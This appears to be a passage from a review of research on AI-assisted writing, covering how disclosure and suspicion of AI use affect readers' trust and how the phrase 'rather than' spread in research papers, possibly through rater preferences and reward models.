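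When honest writers drop a habit, those who keep it, such as an essayist who has always used em dashes, look more suspicious. In the invented example, if human use of the cue falls back from 20% to 5% and AI use stays the same, the probability that a text with the cue is AI-written rises from 46% to 77%.

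## What disclosure and suspicion do to trust

Readers can believe that AI helped with a text because a platform or publisher gives it a label such as "AI-generated", the byline names a model, or the writer admits it. Without disclosure, they may still suspect it from the text's style. Most experiments test labels, bylines and admissions, because researchers can keep the text the same and change only what they tell readers about it. Any difference in the ratings is then a disclosure effect.

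These experiments only partly show how suspicion affects trust. Most readers believe a label, but a suspicious reader may be unsure whether AI wrote the text, or wrong about it. Researchers can label any text, while readers tend to suspect text that sounds like a chatbot, which they may dislike anyway. A reader who suspects that a writer used AI may also suspect the writer of hiding it.

### When the writer admits it

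Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on trust in people who admit to using AI. Trust fell in every experiment, according to the university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who admitted using AI 20% less. Ober gives the sample as more than 5,000 participants, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* gives more than 3,000.

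Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. It fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector.

Schilke and Reimann think trust falls because disclosing AI use makes the behaviour seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for the situation. Students may feel, for example, that grading is the professor's job. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, disclosure made people's work seem less typical of how such work is done, less committed and less authentic, and trust fell as a result. Experiments like this randomise the disclosure but not the perceptions, so they are better evidence that disclosure lowers trust than of why it does.

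The findings give writers a reason not to disclose AI use. As an invented example, suppose a writer loses 10 points of trust by admitting AI use and 20 by being exposed. A writer who says nothing then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. If many writers reason this way, few will admit using AI, and readers will have to guess whether the others used it.

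Writers can also use AI for only part of a text. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested how much the AI's share matters. They asked 261 people in Japan to each read four short texts and rate the author. They then told the participants that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the researchers had made only small corrections.

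Authors seemed less trustworthy, competent and likable the more AI had contributed to their writing. Trust and liking fell most for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. One participant doubted that an apology was sincere after learning that AI had contributed to only 10% of the letter. Perceived competence, however, fell less for personal messages than for factual descriptions.

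The participants' comments suggest that they cared about effort. In 103 comments, they complained that the author had been lazy or had left too much to the machine, and 77 of these came from participants given an AI share of at least half. The most common kind of comment, made 183 times, accepted AI as a helper, and about two-thirds of these concerned AI shares below half.

Disclosure also changed how people read the texts. One participant noticed more technical terms in the sentences highlighted as AI-written and concluded that the human had handled the emotional side, although the software had chosen those sentences at random. Some participants who learned that AI had written none of the text thought better of the author. The size of these shifts is uncertain, because asking people the same questions before and after telling them a new fact suggests that the fact should matter.

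### Labels and bylines

Labels on news headlines have a much smaller effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, half true and half false. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the same articles. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered combined ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 points out of 100, while labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.33. For accuracy alone, the AI label lowered ratings by 3.66 points in this experiment and 2 points in a second one.

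The AI label lowered accuracy ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, so it didn't help readers tell good information from bad. Ratings also fell about as much for human-written headlines that the researchers mislabelled as AI-generated as they did for ChatGPT's. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human ones on a six-point scale. The label lowered ratings by 0.21 points, leaving ChatGPT's labelled headlines about level with unlabelled human ones.

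The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers think "AI-generated" means. The label had no significant effect on ratings when participants read that AI had only improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article, or that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about the same amount when they read no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise.

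A byline can also change how people judge literary style. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of those styles. Then 556 people saw pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style.

| What participants saw | How often they chose GPT-4's passage |
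| --- | --- |
| No names | 55.3% |
| The true authors | 47.8% |
| The authors swapped | 61.5% |

Participants chose the same passages 13.7 percentage points more often when they thought a human had written them. This measures which of two passages they chose, not how much they enjoyed them. Part of the gap may reflect Queneau's reputation, since the human byline named him and the translator. Haverals and Martin also ran the test with neutral labels, but only on language models. The 13 models they tested favored passages labeled as human even more than the people did, choosing GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time under the true labels and 64.1% when the labels were swapped.

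The byline may matter less when readers can check the text. One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose that version when it was correctly labeled, and 6 of 33 chose it when it was labeled as Queneau's. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence, but readers don't seem to have forgiven the mistakes when the text was attributed to a human.

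### Experiments that found little or no penalty

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author. The messages moved people's support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

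Disbelief in the labels can't explain the result, since 92% of the participants who saw one believed it. But the researchers described the model as an "expert", which may have offset some distrust, and they chose topics on which few people have firm opinions. The study was designed to detect gaps of about three points, so it could have missed an effect on perceived accuracy as small as the one Altay and Gilardi found for headlines.

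In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) even found signs that disclosure can help. They recruited 366 people in 11 countries, mostly through the mailing lists of a food policy institute, and gave each a blog post, written by either a researcher or ChatGPT, that summarised a research paper. Regardless of who had actually written the post, they told participants either that it was by humans or that AI had generated it.

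When participants believed a human had written ChatGPT's posts, they rated them 5–6% lower on quality than human posts. The gap almost disappeared when they knew ChatGPT had written them. Presenting a human post as AI-generated made no significant difference. What participants were told about who wrote a post did not affect whether they said they would share it or look up the paper.

Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers sensed something ambiguous about the undisclosed AI posts, and that an honest statement resolved it. If so, this would be an effect of suspicion. But most of the effects are small and only weakly significant, and the sample is unusual because more than 80% of the participants had at least a master's degree. In the disclosure, the researchers also said that they had reviewed the text and took full responsibility for it, an assurance missing from a bare "AI-generated"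 label.

In *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, Licenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies on journalism and found only ten about disclosure. Five of these let them assess its effect on credibility: two found no effect, two found mixed effects and one found a positive effect. Three let them assess its effect on trust: two found no effect and one found mixed effects. The review is good evidence that disclosure doesn't always damage trust in news, but not that it is harmless. Altay and Gilardi's experiment, which did find a penalty, is not among the ten.

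### What might reconcile the results

Losses were largest when participants judged a person and smallest when they judged a message. A professor who uses AI for grading may seem to be neglecting the students, and a friend who uses it for a letter may seem not to care. But someone reading about pay for student athletes can weigh the arguments without forming an opinion of the author. Gallegos and colleagues used messages that relied on facts and logic, and they suggest that such messages persuade people regardless of who wrote them. An AI label might do more to weaken messages that make a more personal appeal.

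Expected effort may explain why personal writing suffers most. People value a thank-you letter partly because someone made the effort to write it, but few readers care how long a headline took. This explanation fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that a label does no measurable harm when readers know that AI only polished the text. It fits Schilke and Reimann's results less well, because in their experiments disclosing even AI proofreading reduced trust. Perhaps people wonder why someone would volunteer such a detail.

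Readers' experience with AI matters too, although the studies disagree about how much. Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it. In Keenan and colleagues' sample, people who had never used AI rated posts half a point lower out of four when they believed AI had generated them. Schilke and Reimann still found a loss of trust among frequent users, so experience may reduce the loss without preventing it.

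Some of the disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because a label that lowers a headline's score by two or three points will produce a significant result in a large experiment and nothing clear in a smaller one. The evidence fits a small penalty for messages and a larger one for people who seem to have neglected something they owed to others. This reading is plausible but not established, because none of these experiments varied the topic, the expected effort and the thing being judged together.

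### The replicant effect

Readers may also distrust unlabeled text if they believe that some of what they are reading comes from a machine. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with profiles of hosts on Airbnb, a site where people rent out their homes. Real hosts had written every profile, so any difference in trust had to come from what participants believed. Participants rated each host's competence, goodwill and honesty, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score out of 100.

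In the first experiment, one group believed that the hosts had written all the profiles, and the other believed that an AI system had. Both groups gave an average score of 66.64. In the second, the researchers told everyone that hosts had written some of the profiles and an AI system had written the rest, without saying which. The more strongly participants believed a profile was AI-generated, the less they trusted the host. Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

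The second experiment can't show whether suspicion caused the distrust, because participants who disliked a host may have been quicker to suspect AI. For the third, the researchers therefore chose 15 profiles that other people had found AI-like and 15 that they had found human-like, then randomly assigned 208 new participants to four groups. The average scores below follow from the effects they report.

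| What participants knew | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| Some are AI-generated, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| Some are AI-generated, and labels say which | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| Some are AI-generated, and participants first rate how likely each one is to be AI | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

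The group without labels comes closest to everyday suspicion. Nobody told these participants which profiles to distrust or asked them to guess, yet the AI-like profiles went from a small advantage to a small disadvantage, a relative loss of 3.1 points. This loss is statistically significant only in the analysis that allows for some people being more trusting than others. Most of it came from higher scores for the human-like profiles rather than lower scores for the AI-like ones, though neither change is clear by itself. Suspicion may therefore work partly by raising ratings of writing that sounds human, which would fit the warmer ratings that some of Nakano and colleagues' participants gave to authors who had used no AI.

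The effect was stronger when participants had to think about authorship. In the group that rated each profile's likely source first, hosts scored 78.3 when participants judged the profile "definitely human-written" and 61.7 when they judged it "definitely AI-generated". Trust was already at its lowest at the mildest rating on the AI side of the scale, so slight suspicion lowered trust about as much as certainty did. In their comments, participants said that AI-generated profiles lacked emotion, and some resented the host for being lazy. They seldom questioned the profiles' accuracy.

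According to Jakesch and colleagues, uniform and mixed sets produced different results because readers can treat AI use as a sign of a host's character only when some hosts used it and others didn't. Most online reading now resembles the mixed set, since models write part of the web. But the experiment took place before most people had used a chatbot, the participants risked no money on their judgements, and the supposed AI system wrote whole profiles, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

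### Suspicion in book reviews

Some readers accuse books of being AI-written without any researcher prompting them. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. A language model marked 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as accusing the book of being AI-written. Dibia checked these by hand, and two turned out to make no such accusation.

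Thirteen of the 38 concerned books about generative AI, where they made up 35% of the critical reviews, compared with less than 6% in every other category. Some readers had strong evidence. One reviewer of a gardening book wrote that the author did not exist and that photographs showed the wrong plants. Others relied on style, such as a reader who pointed to em dashes and sentences with three points. Of the 36 genuine accusations, eight relied mainly on style, seven relied mainly on shallow content, and seven gave no evidence.

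Two reviewers made this accusation about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One wrote that a machine learning textbook read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing. Two reviews are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that people can use the phrase to express dislike of a book that no chatbot could have written. A reviewer of another book suggested AI, poor editing or a foreign author as possible explanations for its bad prose.

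How readers explain a book's faults also varies with its subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about gardening, self-help or history. Reading about chatbots may make readers suspect AI, but these books may also contain more AI-written text, which Dibia couldn't check.

Among critical reviewers, 68% of those who suspected AI gave one star, compared with 50% of the rest. Suspicion may not have lowered their ratings, since a reader may dislike a book first and then blame AI, and the reviews don't show which came first. Suspicion didn't appear to hurt sales, as the accused books ranked no lower on Amazon's lists than the others. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars although half of its most prominent critical reviews accused it of being AI-written. But Dibia studied only bestsellers,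 so any books that suspicion had kept off the lists would not appear in the data.

### Suspicion on LinkedIn

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested whether suspicion affects readers who have seen no AI label. They had two models revise six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Then they showed 214 people four posts each, one original and three revised versions of other posts, without mentioning AI.

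On a five-point scale, the revised posts scored 0.016 higher for trustworthiness than the originals, which is almost no difference. This result is less favourable to AI than that of the British study of political opinions, in which readers trusted the writers of unrecognised AI text more. The models mostly changed the length and layout of these posts, which were already finished, so they had less room to improve them. Posts to which the models were asked to add an idea of their own scored higher for trustworthiness than posts they only refined, even though the idea was not the supposed author's.

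After the participants had rated the posts, the researchers asked them to guess which ones AI had altered, and they did little better than chance. The researchers then asked what they had based their ratings on. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI had rated the revised posts lower than the originals, while those who said they hadn't had rated them slightly higher. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the average showed no penalty even though 64% of the participants said they had paid attention to whether posts sounded like AI.

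The link is weak. A correlation of −0.18 means this answer accounts for about 3% of the differences in how people rated the revised posts. The researchers also didn't control who became suspicious, so participants who found the revised posts too slick may have decided afterwards that the reason was AI, especially since they had just spent several minutes guessing which posts AI had altered.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2021) reports on experiments with suggested replies in a messaging app. People viewed AI negatively, but its use improved how they saw each other.

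## One phrase traced from rater preferences to annoyed readers: "rather than"

Most research on AI style covers one question, such as how often a phrase appears in print, how readers react to it or why models produce it. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied all three for the phrase "rather than". They counted it in papers on language technology, recorded which uses annoyed readers, and tested whether the people and models that rate chatbot answers favour it.

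### How common the phrase became

The researchers compared 4,744 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published in 2019 with 1,821 preprints from 2026 in ACL format. The rate of "rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. No 2019 paper contained the phrase more than 12 times, while the 2026 papers averaged eight uses and one had 69.

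Several other phrases also set one option against another. The table gives their uses per 1,000 words.

| Phrase | 2019 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| not only … but | 0.079 | 0.119 |

Authors now reject alternatives far more often than they did. Few of the new uses of "rather than" replaced similar phrases, since "instead of" and "as opposed to" together lost 0.078 uses, less than a tenth of what "rather than" gained. "X, not Y" probably rose even more steeply, about tenfold after correcting for the many unrelated sentences that the search picked up in the 2019 papers.

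To compare the papers with models' own writing, Zamaraeva and colleagues had several models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" no more often than the 2019 authors did, though its papers were much shorter than requested. GPT-6 Sol used it 2.24 times per 1,000 words when given 2026 abstracts, about twice the rate in the original papers. Three Claude models used it 1.03 to 1.19 times per 1,000 words, almost exactly as often as the 2026 authors. When given 2019 abstracts, the Claude models used it about ten times as often as the original authors had.

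We would expect Claude and the 2026 papers to match if many authors wrote with a similar model, but the match doesn't prove that they did. Some authors may have picked up the phrase from their reading.

Few authors seem to have avoided "rather than" the way many had learned to avoid "delve". Among 807 preprints with more than one version, authors added the phrase in 1,156 of the passages they changed and removed it in 576. They cut the contrast and kept the words before it in only 86 cases, and such a cut is the clearest sign that an author found the contrast unnecessary. Zamaraeva and colleagues made this kind of cut in their own paper. They drafted much of it with Claude, then deleted ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

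### What two readers found annoying

Two of the researchers (A1 and A2) each read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than" in random order, with the neighbouring sentences for context. They marked each use as legitimate, annoying or unsure, based on their immediate reaction. They couldn't see which paper or year a sentence came from, although a sentence about a recent model reveals its date.

A1 found 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying, and A2 found none. Of the 652 uses from the general sample of 2026 papers, A1 found 11.5% annoying and A2 found 8.3%.

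A1 and A2 seldom objected to the same sentences. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Across the whole set, A1 marked 91 uses as annoying and A2 marked 66, but they shared only 19, compared with about six expected by chance. Some of this disagreement arose because each reader was inconsistent. When 80 sentences came up again without warning, A1 gave the same label 76% of the time and A2 84%. But Zamaraeva and colleagues report that each reader agreed with their own earlier "annoying" labels far more than with the other's.

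The main weakness of this evidence is that A1 and A2 wrote the paper and expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. The source of each use was hidden from them, but they could still have recognised the newer style and reacted to it.

A third annotator, A5, labelled 51 of the same sentences and found 12 of 16 uses from 2019 annoying, compared with 17 of 26 from the general 2026 sample. Zamaraeva and colleagues report these labels in an appendix but leave them out of their main results. The numbers are small and A5 was clearly easier to annoy, but these labels do not support the difference between the years. All the annotators are language technology researchers who speak English as a second language, so the results may not apply to other readers.

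### From one use to a whole paper

Even on A1's and A2's labels, about nine in ten of the 2026 uses are unobjectionable. A paper can still annoy a reader because it contains so many. If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, and a paper contains k uses, then the probability that at least one of them annoys the reader is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that none of the k uses annoys the reader. The median 2026 paper contains six uses, so the probability that at least one annoys the reader is 1 − 0.885^6, or 52%, for A1 and 1 − 0.917^6, or about 41%, for A2. Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the formula to the actual number of uses in each paper and estimated that 51% of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy A1 and 42% contain one that would annoy A2. For 2019 papers, the estimates are about 1% or less.

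Both how often papers use the phrase and how they use it contribute to this change. A 2026 paper that used the phrase only once would annoy A1 11.5% of the time. A paper that used it six times, but as inoffensively as 2019 papers did, would annoy A1 about 9% of the time.

The formula treats the uses in a paper as independent, which is doubtful for A2 because the uses A2 found annoying were concentrated in certain papers. A2 marked both uses as annoying in 24 pairs from the same paper, compared with about six expected by chance. If the annoying uses are concentrated in fewer papers, more papers have none, so 42% is probably too high. A1's labels showed no clear concentration. Authors who relied heavily on the phrase did not use it more carefully. In papers with at least 35 uses, both readers found 12% of the sampled uses annoying.

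The calculation also explains how two readers can disagree about individual sentences and still agree that recent papers are annoying. They object to different uses of "rather than", but a paper with eight uses is likely to include at least one that bothers each of them.

### What the annoying uses have in common

"Rather than" can be useful when it reports a real choice, as in "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations", one of the examples the annotators saw before they started. A1 and A2 both disliked "this is counted rather than assumed", since no researcher would admit to assuming a number that should be counted.

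Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether annoying uses of "rather than" generally disparage the option they reject. They had GPT-6 Sol rate how favourably an author presented each of the two options, from −2 to +2, without seeing the readers' labels. In the uses that annoyed A1, the preferred option scored 2.21 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 0.86 points in the legitimate uses. For A2, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94. A phrase such as "meaningful signals rather than artifacts" praises one option and belittles the other. In about a fifth of the legitimate uses, authors present the rejected option more favourably, for example when they admit a limitation. Claude separately rated 549 of the uses, with similar results.

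Another explanation is that the rejected option is often a straw man, a position that no competent researcher would defend. Annoying uses did tend to contain more straw men, but the four people who looked for them applied very different standards. In the same 151 sentences, one person found 7 and another found 42.

In a disavowal, the author names a stronger claim and says they aren't making it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". This can sound odd if nobody would have thought they were making it. In a set of sentences from real and GPT-written papers, A1 found 52% of the disavowals annoying, compared with 9% of the other uses of "rather than". A2 found 21% of the disavowals and 5% of the other uses annoying.

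Disavowals also seem to be new. None of the 2019 or GPT-4o uses in that set were disavowals, but 11% of the 2026 authors' uses and 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were. They became more common when models revised their papers in response to a critical review, perhaps because a model answers a complaint about exaggerated claims by listing what it does not claim. In Claude's papers, disavowals rose from 11% of uses in first drafts to 23% in revisions, and the share of uses that annoyed A1 rose from 10% to 23%.

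Disavowals can't be the whole explanation. They also became more common when GPT-6 Sol revised its papers, but the share of its uses of "rather than" that annoyed A1 fell from 24% to 16%. Zamaraeva and colleagues also defined the disavowal category after reading the labelled sentences and used two language models to apply it. A2 has not yet labelled the sentences from Claude's papers.

Peng and colleagues found a similar problem with "not X, but Y" in Mandarin. They classified 307 uses by commercial models by whether the context gave a reason to reject X. For example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just replaced the CPU without success, but there is no reason to reject the CPU if nothing in the context suggested it. They found that 52.8% of the models' uses were correct but unnecessary and 1.3% were wrong, while 33.3% of 33 uses by human writers were unnecessary.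 A model assigned these labels, and the researchers checked only the labels for the commercial models' uses.

### A sign of AI that misled readers

Readers may also take "rather than" as evidence that a model wrote the text. Zamaraeva and colleagues had A5 and another colleague, A3, read 303 short passages and judge whether a person or a model wrote each one. A third of them contained no contrasting phrase.

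A3 and A5 were both more suspicious of passages with "rather than". Among passages from 2019 papers, A3 suspected 41% of those with the phrase and 21% of those without it, while A5 suspected 24% and 11%. Nobody could have used a chatbot to write a paper in 2019, so these suspicions were all false, and they were about twice as common for passages with the phrase.

The two readers also could not tell GPT's passages from those written in 2019. Given one random passage of each kind, the probability of finding GPT's more suspicious was 47% for A3 and 59% for A5, neither significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Russell and colleagues' experienced annotators did far better, but they read whole articles. A3 and A5 had only a few sentences to judge by and relied partly on a cue that misled them.

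Suspicion of AI writing doesn't fully explain the annoyance. A2 was somewhat more annoyed by the phrase when the paper seemed AI-written, but A1 was not. Frequent use of the phrase may therefore irritate readers who aren't thinking about AI, and make others suspect AI even if the phrase doesn't bother them.

### Whether raters and reward models favour it

If raters prefer answers with "rather than", preference training could teach models to use it more. Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for this preference in four public preference datasets. They calculated how much the odds of a rater choosing an answer changed when it contained the phrase, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

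| Dataset | Rater | Pairs of answers | Odds ratio for "rather than" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 7,000 | 1.37 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 22,000 | 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 |

If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, the one with the phrase would win 58% of the time at an odds ratio of 1.37, and 52% of the time at 1.09. The human raters therefore favoured the phrase more than the models did. But answers with the phrase may also compare options more carefully, and raters may have rewarded the comparison.

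The strength of these preferences doesn't predict which phrases became more common in papers. Human raters also favoured "instead of", with odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.31, yet it became rarer in papers. "Not only … but" raised a response's odds of being preferred in all four datasets, but its use in papers grew by only 50%.

The researchers then used reward models to try to isolate the phrase's effect. They took 424 sentences from real papers and made two altered versions of each, one without the "rather than" clause and one with that clause replaced by another of about the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models, all from the Skywork family, scored all three versions.

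The models preferred the original sentence to the shortened one in 76–89% of cases. Much of this preference was for more text, since adding a replacement clause recovered 54–70% of the lost score. The original still beat the version with the replacement clause in 67–71% of cases. This remaining preference may be for the contrast, but Claude invented the replacement clauses, and the author's real details may have fit the paper better.

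A model acting as judge can also favour a contrast that has no purpose. Peng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare answers containing "not X, but Y" with versions that kept only Y, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. Its average score was 0.630 when the context gave no reason to reject X and 0.632 when the contrast was useful. GPT-6.1 Sol's preference was much weaker, but it didn't distinguish between useful and useless contrasts either. When the contrast was unnecessary, three of the study's five reward models also preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", one had only a weak preference, and one preferred the reverse order.

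Training a model to be honest might encourage it to qualify its claims in this way. UltraFeedback allows a limited test, because it randomly assigned models instructions to be, for example, helpful or honest. The odds that an answer contained "rather than" were 1.15 times as high under the honesty instruction as under the helpfulness instruction. If a tenth of the helpful answers contained the phrase, the honesty instruction would raise the share to about 11%. The random assignment is good evidence that the instruction caused the difference, but the effect is small, the models date from 2023, and prompting is not the same as training. Asking models to state how confident they were did not increase their use of the phrase.

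### Training stages that show no rise

The strongest evidence against the preference explanation comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions write papers from the same abstracts. The table shows how many times each version used "rather than" per 1,000 words.

| Version | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
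| --- | --- | --- |
| After learning from example answers | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| After preference training | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Final model, after training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Papers by the original authors | 0.07 | 1.11 |

Tülu 3's preference data slightly favour "rather than", but the final model used the phrase no more than the version trained only on examples. So in this case, where outsiders can see both the data and the model, the raters' preference didn't produce the habit. The test is small, though, because each version wrote only one short first draft per abstract and used the phrase fewer than 30 times across all its drafts.

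Peng and colleagues found the opposite for Mandarin, where Tülu 3 used "not X, but Y" slightly more after preference training, by 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters. But their evidence that the preference data caused the increase is weak. Among about 272,000 pairs in Tülu 3's data, only 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction. After adjusting for length and the share of Chinese text, they found no clear preference for it in the data for Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, another open model.

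Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't always make models overuse the phrase. They suspect the cause is the particular preference data and training goals of commercial developers. That would explain why GPT and Claude models use the phrase so much more than Tülu 3, but the developers keep those data secret. A better test would need a model that overuses the phrase and whose training is public.

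### Judging one answer and reading many

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the way developers collect preferences leads raters to reward a phrase that annoys readers. A rater compares two answers to one prompt. If one answer says what it is not claiming, it may seem more careful and honest, so the rater chooses it. Someone who reads a whole paper sees this again and again, and someone who reads many papers sees it hundreds of times. The rater's choice can't reflect how annoying this repetition is, because the rater never experiences it.

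Suppose, in an invented example, that a reader slightly likes the phrase at first but likes it less each time.

| Encounter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six raters, one answer each | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +12 |
| One reader, all six answers | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

All six raters approve of the phrase, so a developer who trains on their choices will make it more common. But someone who reads all six answers would prefer a model that used it less. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because each would still see the phrase only once.

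This account may also explain why Miletić and Falk's participants favoured AI-improved passages when comparing pairs, while those interviewed were negative about AI writing. The interviewees said they suspected a model partly because of limited variety in vocabulary and sentence length, which is easier to notice over many texts than in a single pair.

However, the annotation data do not show that repetition makes each use more annoying. A1 felt increasingly irritated by the phrase, but the share of uses A1 marked as annoying stayed about the same after the first fifth of the sentences. A2's share was higher in the second of two labelling sessions but didn't rise within either. Neither reader was more likely to find a use annoying when another "rather than" appeared close by.

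The data better support a simpler version of the conjecture, in which each use of "rather than" has roughly a one in ten chance of annoying a reader, however many came before it. Raters' choices could partly reflect this annoyance, since some raters would mark down an answer with a use they disliked. But if raters dislike different uses, as A1 and A2 did, each objection affects only a few choices, while mild approval of the other uses adds up. Nobody has tested whether this happens in real preference data.

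Genre may also matter, because the preference data come from general chatbot requests, and a contrast that seems considerate in conversation can sound like a sales pitch in a scientific paper. *Artificial Epanorthosis* reports that Claude models used emphatic corrections such as "not X, but Y" about twice as often as people did in speeches (33.5 against 14.9 per 10,000 words), but much less often than people did in informal answers to questions (1.3 against 8.2). The samples are small, and neither difference would be significant after correcting for the number of genres tested.

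Developers could penalise the phrase directly, but models might then draw the same contrast in other words. When GPT-6 Sol revised the papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94, so the two together became slightly more common. When the Claude models removed "rather than" from a sentence, they usually didn't replace it with another contrast, though two of the three added "X, not Y" in new sentences.

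Zamaraeva and colleagues recommend asking many readers to judge whole texts. A developer could also show each rater several answers from the same model before asking for a preference. Either method would take more time than comparing two short answers, but it would let raters object to a habit they can't see in one answer.

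## Whether the style feeds back through training data and raters

Language models learn from published text, and people now publish a lot of text that models helped to write. This could create a feedback loop. New models trained on some of that text could preserve or strengthen the earlier models' style, and raters could come to prefer a style they see every day. Each generation of models would then write in a stronger version of the style than the last, even if no developer wanted it to.

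*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this training loop from a social one, in which people read model-written text and pass on some of its habits. The social loop can occur without new models, and the rise of "delve" in podcasts may be an example. The training loop also depends on what data developers collect and how they train on it, which outsiders can seldom see.

### A simple model of the loop

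Suppose that models write a share *a* of all new text, and that people use some phrase at a constant rate *h*. Each new model trains on the latest round of text and uses the phrase *k* times as often as that text does. If the phrase's rate in one round is x, then

next x = (1 − a) × h + a × k × x

The first term is the part that people write and the second is the part that models write. If a × k is below 1, the rate settles at

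x = (1 − a) × h ÷ (1 − a × k)

If models write 30% of new text (a = 0.3) and use a phrase at twice its rate in their training data (k = 2), the phrase's overall rate settles at 0.7h ÷ 0.4, or 1.75h, where h is the rate in human writing. With k = 4, a × k is 1.2, and the rate never settles. The rate settles only when a × k is below 1, so the share of model-written text matters as much as the multiplier. A phrase with k = 2 settles only while models write less than half of new text.

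But developers can keep old text. Suppose the collection starts with ten rounds' worth of human text, each round adds one more round's worth of text, and each model trains on everything collected so far. The table gives the phrase's rate in the collection as a multiple of h, with a = 0.3.

| | k = 2, new text replaces old | k = 2, new text joins old | k = 4, new text replaces old | k = 4, new text joins old |
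| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 1 round | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| After 10 rounds | 1.75 | 1.18 | 24.4 | 1.64 |
| Eventually | 1.75 | 1.75 | no limit | no limit |

Keeping the old text greatly slows the loop but doesn't change its outcome, because the original human text becomes a shrinking share of the training data.

The model leaves out a lot. Language models write a rising share of new text, authors edit what chatbots give them, developers filter what they collect, and people pick up phrases from what they read. If human writers moved a tenth of the way from h to the rate in the collection, the first example would settle at 1.91h. A phrase also can't keep multiplying forever, because a text has only so much room for it.

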